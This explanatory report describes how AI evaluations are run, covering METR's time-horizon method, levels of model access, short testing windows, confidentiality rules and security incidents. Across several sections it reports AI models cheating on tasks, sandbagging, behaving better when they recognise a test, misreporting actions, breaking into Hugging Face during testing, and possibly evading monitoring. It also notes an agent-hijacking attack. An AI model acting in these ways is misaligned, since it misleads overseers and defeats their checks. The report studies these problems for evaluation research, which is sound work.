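# Running AI evaluations in practice: what makes them hard to carry out, repeat and interpret

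## What running an AI evaluation involves, and who does it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, with a defined way of scoring the result. For example, an evaluation might measure how well a model writes software, or check whether a determined user can get past the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. AI companies test their models during development and before release, and independent organisations and government institutes test many of the same models.

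Most evaluations test large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A simple one puts a question to the model and compares the reply with a known answer. Evaluators now also test agents, which are language models that can use tools to run programs, edit files or browse the web, and that take many steps to reach a goal. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that an agent's mistakes can compound from step to step, and that a strong model may find solutions the test's designers never thought of. In one flight-booking task, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. It failed the test as written, although its solution served the customer better.

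### One evaluation from start to finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests models from the leading AI companies. Its best-known evaluation estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the estimates and describes how the staff run the test.

METR starts from a set of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check. In a similar task invented for Anthropic's guide, an agent must repair a login system that lets users in when they leave the password field empty. A grader, the piece of logic that scores the attempt, then runs tests to see whether the repaired system rejects an empty password. For most of its tasks, METR also pays skilled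 professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same work under the same instructions. It uses the time they take to measure the task's difficulty.

Next the evaluator needs access to the model, which usually runs on the developer's servers. The evaluator reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive its reply. With an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar API behaviour. When anyone can download the model's files, METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and retains no data, because the tasks are private. Either way, the result applies to one snapshot, or checkpoint, which is a fixed version of a model that its developer may keep changing.

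A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in a harness, or scaffold. This software gives the model its prompts and tools, carries out the commands it writes, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. Anthropic's engineers stress that a test of an agent measures the model and harness working together. METR uses a small "dev set" of tasks, separate from the main set, to pick the harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Tuning the harness on the tasks used for scoring would lead an evaluator to overestimate the model. Some of this software is shared, such as Inspect, an open-source framework built by the UK's AI Security Institute that METR (2026) describes as widely adopted.

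METR then launches six independent attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. Each attempt ends when the agent finishes or reaches its limit on time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so a single attempt would not show how reliably it succeeds. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. The chance that it passes three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while the chance that it passes at least once in three is about 98%. In theory the 1,000 runs take METR about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair, and the staff start again.

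Automatic scores are still provisional. Every run leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. For many models this includes some form of the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. METR searches the transcripts for cheating, meaning attempts that earn credit by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then settle the scores. When METR (2025) evaluated GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating. A transcript can also be wrong about what happened, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript from the outcome, the actual state of things when the attempt ends.

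METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, from setting up access to finishing the analysis. It publishes an estimate once the model is public and its staff are confident in the number, but it skips some models because its capacity is limited. Developers usually report their own tests in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its capabilities, risks and safeguards.

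### Reading a time horizon

METR publishes a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. It relies on the finding that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the models then available succeeded at almost every task that took people under four minutes and at fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about four hours.

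METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to each model's results. One way to write it is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. For an invented model with h at two hours and b at 1, the curve gives these values:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
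| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes. These figures measure how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average, and an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

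METR's time horizons depend on which humans the model is compared with and what kind of work is tested. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, without the background knowledge of someone who already knows the project. One of the original study's main researchers, writing for METR (2026), reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

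The method also needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it cannot. If a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR's estimate has no firm upper end, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of them asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), the staff members who carried out that update, add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

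### The main kinds of test

METR's evaluation is an agent test, one of four kinds of evaluation described in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute). The cheapest kind is the automated question set. The model answers questions on a subject such as chemistry, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts. Evaluators check the second model's marking against human scores before relying on it. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, but UK AISI found that open-ended ones give a much fuller picture of what a model can do.

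To evaluate agents, the institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a piece of text (the "flag") hidden in a target computer system. These challenges can be scored automatically, because the agent either produces the flag or does not.

In expert red teaming, a specialist has a long, open-ended session with the model. The specialist may work through the steps of a defined scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This is closer to real use than a question set, but it takes up experts' time, and UK AISI usually ran each scenario only once.

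An uplift study measures how AI help changes people's performance on a task. One group attempts the task with AI help, another with existing tools such as internet search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Evaluators cannot ask participants to carry out the harmful acts they worry about, so they have to choose harmless tasks from which they can still learn something about the dangerous ones.

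Because the most thorough methods take too many resources to use everywhere, UK AISI planned its testing in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying or surprising result would trigger one to two weeks of tailored work and some red teaming, and a large jump in capability would call for several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The institute acknowledged that it did not know how well the quick tests predict the results of the thorough ones. This is a weakness in the plan, because a dangerous capability that the quick tests miss would not trigger the thorough tests that could find it.

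### Who runs the tests, and what they want to know

Developers run evaluations to find out whether their latest change made the product better or worse. Anthropic's guide separates capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from regression evaluations, where the pass rate should stay near 100% and a drop warns of a problem. The guide claims that teams with a good set of tests can move to a new model in days, while competitors spend weeks checking it by hand. Developers also test for dangerous capabilities before a release. Scores are useful for marketing too, and according to The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons.

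Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer, and many are small. According to the newspaper's April 2026 portrait, METR was three years old and had about 30 people. Its money comes mainly from philanthropic foundations. The large AI companies give it no cash, but they do give it free computing credits in return for help testing their models, so it still depends on them for some of its resources. Such groups want to give the public a credible picture of AI progress.

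Pour (2024), in *Third-Party Evals*, described an even smaller organization, Harmony Intelligence, which had four research engineers and had worked with two leading AI developers and a government. He wanted tests whose results would change somebody's mind, and complained that when many evaluations do raise an alarm, people dismiss the finding as unimportant. He said much of the daily work was basic software engineering, such as starting virtual machines and wiping them between runs. He also objected that evaluations were still voluntary, which left companies with too little incentive to prioritize them.

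Government institutes want to check companies' claims independently and give the state early warning of risks. UK AISI can also draw on national-security expertise, which helps because modelling in detail how someone might misuse AI often requires secret information about the people who might try. UK AISI aimed to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing a danger threshold. It did not offer to certify any model as safe, because it considered the science too immature.

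Many people who use evaluation results don't run the tests themselves. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked 19 practitioners in academia, industry and policy how they used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with an agreed metric. Academics mostly accepted public benchmarks as a measure of research progress, while people in product and policy work often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, including those their own organisations had built. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one.

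### What kind of evidence practitioners give

Interviews like these are one of three sources on how evaluation works in practice. The second is what evaluators write about their own work, as METR, UK AISI, Anthropic and Pour have done. These accounts have the most practical detail, and they are most convincing where the writer has nothing to gain, as when METR admits to broken infrastructure and repeated restarts. They are less convincing about how well the organisation's methods work overall, and Anthropic's guide promotes a practice that its customers need to build on its products. The third source is the reports that evaluators publish with their results, which link a difficulty to a particular model and score.

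Interview studies let people speak anonymously, but they reach few people. Hardy and colleagues interviewed only people in the United States, all in September 2024. They found some participants through others' recommendations and acknowledged that the sample was heavily skewed by gender. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on interviews with ten people, most in North America, whom the researchers recruited through their own networks. The researchers warned that they might have missed critical voices. Staff at the companies that train the most advanced models rarely take part. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) mostly built products on other companies' models, which they accessed through APIs. Such people can describe testing a finished model, but not how a developer tests one before release.

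Evaluators given access to a developer's internal information usually sign confidentiality agreements, so they disclose less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, used internal data and staff interviews to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It reports that Anthropic exercised its right to redact, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its broadest conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. Readers know about these gaps only because METR had secured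 the right to disclose them. An evaluator without that right could publish a report with similar gaps that readers would not know about.

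## Getting access to the model and enough time to test it

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test one before release, and developers mostly give it voluntarily. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that evaluators have to "stay on their good side". He blamed short testing windows and limited access on this dependence. Two months later, executives of six large technology companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but this pledge was also voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of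 the work, and that they usually share non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### What an evaluator needs from the developer

Developers may keep changing a model until shortly before release, so evaluators need access to the version that the public will get. If they test only an earlier one, they may miss an ability that later training added or report a fault that the developer has already fixed. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

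Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they also use separate programs called classifiers to screen prompts and answers. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs a helpful-only version, which lacks the refusal training, and a way to switch the classifiers off. Otherwise, the evaluator may count refusals and blocked answers as failures and conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. The mistake would come to light only when somebody found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. But an evaluator who gets only the unprotected version can't tell whether the safeguards would stop anyone. UK AISI therefore asked for the helpful-only model, the version meant for release, and control over the safeguards.

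Fine-tuning is extra training on examples that the evaluator chooses, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. An evaluator who can't fine-tune a model may declare it harmless even though someone else could bring out much more ability with further training. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*) consider fine-tuning especially valuable for evaluating models that anyone can download or that customers can fine-tune through an API.

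The chain of thought helps to explain why a model failed a task. The model may be unable to do it, may refuse, or may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The final answer can look much the same in each case, so an evaluator who sees only the answer may mistake a deliberate failure for a real limit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) acknowledges that assessors might be able to spot some sandbagging only by reading the chain of thought.

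Some evaluators also want to see the probabilities a model computes as it writes. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but an ordinary user sees only the token that is selected. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous short answer once in 10,000 attempts. A test of 1,000 attempts would miss that answer about 90% of the time, and the evaluator might conclude that the model never gives it. With log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of these probabilities, the evaluator could see the risk without running thousands of attempts.

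Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need more than ordinary access to models. Apollo tests models for deception, and its main worry is evaluation awareness: a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited o3's reasoning. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which it suspected a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An ordinary API doesn't let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning, so an outsider without special access couldn't have run this experiment.

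Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model's activations, the internal values it computes while working. It found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in its reasoning in only 0.8%. An outside evaluator with just the chain of thought would have seen the smaller figure. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to at least activations, fine-tuning, the raw chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's internal sense of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Apollo has an interest in wider access, which would help its own work. Apollo's evidence from Mythos Preview also depends on Anthropic's method for reading activations, which outsiders can't easily check without similar access.

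Finally, evaluators need information and help from developers. A low score can come from a weak model or a badly configured test, and the developer's internal results help evaluators tell which. Without those results, an evaluator may report a problem in its own set-up as a limit of the model. Charnock and colleagues report that, for one earlier evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Developers also know which prompts and tools help a model perform best, so UK AISI asked for regular technical discussions with their staff before and during testing.

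### Levels of access and the EU Code of Practice

Two companies that say they gave outsiders "pre-deployment access" may mean very different things, so Charnock and colleagues describe access along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Black-box access, the most basic level, lets the evaluator send prompts and read the output. It can also include a helpful-only version of the model, the chain of thought, and classifiers that can be turned on and off. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access provides all the activations and gradients (the signals used to adjust the model during training) and lets the evaluator change the fine-tuning objective.

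The information a company shares with evaluators can cover its training data, how it deploys the model, its internal evaluations and its safeguards. The company can disclose each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For internal evaluations, a minimal disclosure consists of assertions about what the company found. A substantial disclosure describes the methods, sample sizes and statistical uncertainty, and a comprehensive one includes full reports and transcripts.

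The researchers combine these dimensions into three access levels, each of which includes the one before it:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and switchable classifiers | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks tokens | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to classifiers |
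| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds settings used in deployment and detailed evaluation methods | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |
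| Matching term in the EU Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The last row refers to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code says that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it doesn't list what an evaluator should receive. Charnock and colleagues infer part of that list from the Code's other requirements. For example, signatories must give outsiders the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought, for monitoring after release. The researchers reason that providing the same things before release would be about as burdensome and risky, so the Code probably requires that too. They acknowledge that others could read the Code differently, and that meeting "best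 practice" doesn't guarantee compliance.

Charnock and colleagues place white-box access beyond the state of the art because, as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. Apollo Research points out that, under the Code, a company's in-house evaluators should already have access to activations and gradients where appropriate, and argues that outsiders need equivalent access to test for loss of control. They disagree over whether "state of the art" describes what companies already do or what the danger requires. If it describes what companies already do, a company that has never given evaluators white-box access could cite its own practice as the standard.

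More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities reduce the number of attempts a test needs, which helps when time is short. But an evaluator with only a few days can't make much use of hundreds of pages of internal reports. Documents also can't replace access to the model's internals when the evaluator is looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

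### How much time evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues call for evaluators to have 20 business days even at the lowest access level. That is around four times as long as the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, which the researchers put at about a week. They say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed, so they find only the obvious problems.

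UK AISI has three tiers of testing, from quick automated tests to full red teaming. If evaluators run them one after another, the first two take two to four weeks, and the third would probably overrun the Code's 20 days. A one-week window is long enough for the automated tests at best, and the institute warned that these have low accuracy and may not show the best a model can do.

More testing time can reverse a finding. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the testers understand how the system was built, and they found two security flaws. They first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but after further analysis they combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, producing an attack that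 worked about half the time.

UK AISI tries to save time by doing as much as possible before the model arrives. Its staff design and review the experiments and draft the report before they start connecting the model to their systems. The draft covers the background, the tasks, the scoring and the kind of claims the results might support. The institute compares this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before they see the data. Working this way moves most of the quality control out of the rushed testing period and makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis afterwards. But staff can finalize the prompts and settings only once they have the model, and a plan written in advance can't anticipate everything a new model will do.

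UK AISI also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the company plans to release. This could add weeks of testing without delaying the launch. But the institute said that what counts as similar is an open scientific question, and a model can change a good deal in its last weeks of development. Evaluators would still need some time with the final snapshot to check that the results carry over.

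By July 2026, some testers had days instead of weeks before a release, they told Axios. Researchers also often had to share a single API endpoint (the address through which their programs reach the model) with other testers, under a limit on how much they could use it. Such a limit can restrict testing as much as a short deadline. A test that needs 1,000 runs of six hours each takes five days with 50 runs going at once, but 25 days with ten. An evaluator who doesn't have that long has to cut the number of tasks or attempts, which makes the result less certain. Axios didn't report how many testers faced these conditions or which companies imposed them, so it's unclear how common they are.

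### The developer's side

Giving outside evaluators access also takes up the developer's staff time. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested Anthropic's models for abilities such as gathering resources and copying themselves. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that the company expected the testing to be straightforward but had to provide full-time scientific and engineering support, which took people away from its own evaluations. Outside testing can therefore take some staff time away from internal testing, at least when a company has few people who can do either.

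The ARC audit also showed how independence can weaken a test. Auditors usually keep their methods from the company so that it can't prepare for them. After reading ARC's final report, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped ARC find worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach, because they knew better how to get strong performance out of their models. Similarly, UK AISI wanted guarantees that developers wouldn't log its tests, and was still working out how much to tell them without revealing its full methods.

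Developers also worry about security. Someone who studies log-probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design, and a helpful-only model could assist in a cyberattack. An evaluator that works with several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, audit logs, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, although setting these up takes staff time too. UK AISI gave each company and each test a code name, and restricted information to staff on named lists.

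In November 2025, OpenAI said it had given GPT-5's evaluators early checkpoints, selected internal results and, where needed, a promise not to keep their data. It said testers of cyber and biological risks used versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought. This is the company's description of its own practice. By default, OpenAI offered only models that were ready or intended for public use, and evaluators had to show why they needed anything more. It also offers to pay evaluators in money or computing credits, whatever they find, and some decline.

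OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its experiments rather than repeat them. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the model into something dangerous. Few outsiders have the infrastructure for these experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked external reviewers to examine its methods over several weeks. It changed parts of the process based on their suggestions and explained why it rejected others.

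The report on third-party assessments from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, identifies three purposes for outside work: confirming what the developer did, testing the model with independent methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. Each calls for different access. A reviewer who confirms a method may need mainly documents, while an independent tester needs much more time with the model. The Forum recommends sharing the minimum information necessary and acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Its report lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they may investigate. This is efficient when the developer wants to find problems, but it gives outsiders little protection when the developer doesn't.

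### What METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually clear about the access METR received. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint through its API, a "railfree" version (apparently one with safeguards removed), and the raw chain of thought. It also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and updated answers to METR's questionnaire about risk. METR does not list access to fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations, so this was black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' terms, along with some useful information.

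GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's estimate of its time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how the staff scored the cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. It based this judgement, which bears on the model's safety, on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

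OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found this reassuring, because a company that detects and reports minor misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. But if OpenAI detected fewer incidents with a future model, the model might be better behaved or it might have learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR said that telling these apart would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation doesn't provide.

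### When to test

Testing the finished model shortly before release lets the evaluator examine what customers will use while the company can still delay the launch or add safeguards in response to the results. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that independent assessors test representative models that are close to release or already public, because earlier versions may have quirks that never reach users.

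Critics answer that a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor during development. And much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere staff use it. Tests of the model alone can't assess those procedures.

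One alternative is to test during training. UK AISI suggested testing whenever a model in training overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about models working against it:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
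- No model attempted it while staff were using the model internally.
- The company would have detected the reasoning behind it.

Testing the finished model mainly checks the second claim. Checking the others requires examining training, internal use and monitoring, over a much longer period.

Apollo Research accepts that a company knows its own training runs far better than an outside evaluator can, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building a model. A specialist group could spread the cost of those skills across several developers, and could report its conclusion without revealing a company's secrets. Apollo says this works only if such assessments become normal practice, since a single cooperative company would not support a specialist field. Training data and code are also among the things developers guard most closely, and an assessment of a half-trained model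 may be out of date by the time it is finished.

Another option is to assess the company as a whole at regular intervals. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for faster changes. Each finding would lapse when the conditions behind it no longer held. UK AISI also gave reasons to return to a model after release, since a company may add web search or a fine-tuning service, or outsiders may publish a better harness, and an old result would then understate what the model can do. Good company procedures don't show what a particular new model can do, so somebody still has to test it. Company-wide reviews also require far more confidential information. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible.

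In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", which could in principle support all these kinds of testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they could receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. METR would examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to review the company's internal alignment tests.

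This goes well beyond a week with an API, but critics said it fell short of the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but saw it as a retreat from Altman's commitment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that no assessor could see the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She wanted assessors to talk to employees because employees can tell them what they are missing.

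Being on site doesn't guarantee enough time, either. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, after an initial offer of two. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In a statement to NPR about the new programme, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved.

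## Confidentiality and the right to publish

An outside evaluator testing an unreleased model has to learn things that the developer hides from its competitors. The evaluator also has reason to hide its questions from the developer, because a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen them. When a test concerns weapons or hostile groups, some of the information may be a state secret. The rules that protect these secrets affect who can check a result, what the developer can fix and how much the public gets to read.

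### Whose secrets they are

In an August security update, METR (2026) sorted the company data it works with into four categories by sensitivity. The least sensitive category is what METR has already published. The second covers unpublished results from public models and the API keys (codes that let a program use a model) for those models. The third covers outputs from private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to models without the usual safeguards. The most sensitive category covers a model's architecture and training, its release date, and incidents inside the company.

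The evaluator's secrets are mostly test questions and attack methods. techUK (2024), a British trade association for technology companies, reported that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on the answers. If it knew an attack, it could block the attack's exact wording and leave the underlying weakness in place. Some of these secrets are temporary. METR, for example, eventually publishes much of its methodology, tasks and infrastructure.

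UK AISI planned to publish selected results but withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. The last category includes how to build certain weapons and what the government knows about the people trying to build them. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute publishes its research and also helps Britain's national security agencies prepare for new threats. Its staff therefore have to keep all three kinds of secret.

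### What secrecy costs in daily work

In February 2026, METR described how it protects confidential information by assigning everything, including its funding and its relationships with AI companies, to one of six levels, from public to restricted within METR. The levels appear as prefixes on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember them. The most restricted level covers information about unreleased models, including which company made them and when METR is testing them, and only the researchers directly involved may know it.

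METR staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". METR's agent software is public, and METR's core team can read the code that analyses results, but for each evaluation METR makes secret copies of both that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

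Many of the rules concern leaks that a careful person might not think of. A meeting's title may appear on the screen outside the room. An employee who bets on a public prediction market may be using inside information. Even a truthful "no" can reveal something. If staff deny having access to two companies' models and decline to comment on a third, the listener can guess that they have access to the third. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong.

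Staff must also be careful when they talk about AI in general. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. But outside official communications, METR asks them not to make sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, because a listener could take this as news about unreleased models. This limits what some of the people who know most about these models can say in public.

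METR doesn't estimate how much time all this takes, but some of the drawbacks are easy to see. When someone fixes a bug in one secret copy of the code, somebody has to copy the fix to the others. Only researchers on an evaluation can see the model's output, so fewer colleagues can spot a mistake, which matters in such a small organisation. UK AISI, which uses code names and named lists of staff, accepts a similar drawback, because colleagues outside the need-to-know group can't help with a problem until someone adds them to it.

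### Two security incidents at METR

Evaluators also have to keep secrets from outsiders who try to break in. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through a web page that was supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had built the page largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login, so anyone could use the page for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used public models with about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

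METR explained that the theft was hard to notice because it looked like normal work. Its staff are used to heavy usage and to strange error messages, especially when they test unreleased models. METR wasn't paying for the usage, so it got no bill that could have revealed the theft, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR's internal barriers limited the damage, because this researcher had no access to sensitive data or models.

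In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search for weak points and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a database open to queries through its transcript website, and a bug in the query feature made it possible to reach unpublished results. The database should have held only data from less sensitive models, but it also contained some from sensitive ones.

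An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same feature in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. While it investigated, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data, which must have interrupted some of their work. A few days later, it put the faulty feature back online without noticing the bug.

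METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, increased its monitoring and hired a security lead. It can afford these measures. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. An evaluator as small as Harmony Intelligence would find them much harder to afford. This could shut small evaluators out of sensitive work, since developers have good reason to prefer partners who can protect a model.

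The conclusion that nobody read sensitive data comes from METR and the security firm it hired. Before publication, METR also showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response.

### Hiding the test from the developer

A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so every test question passes through them. UK AISI therefore wanted guarantees that developers wouldn't log its tests. OpenAI has promised some evaluators that it won't keep their data. METR's security update also mentions public models with zero data retention (ZDR), a setting under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers. An evaluator usually can't check whether a company is keeping such a promise, so it has to rely on trust and the contract.

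Without logs, a developer learns only what the evaluator decides to share, which may be too little to fix the problem. If the evaluator reports only that it got past a model's safeguards, the developer has to find the weakness on its own. With the exact prompts, the developer could fix the weakness quickly, but the evaluator would then need a new attack for the next model, because the old one would show only whether the developer had fixed that weakness.

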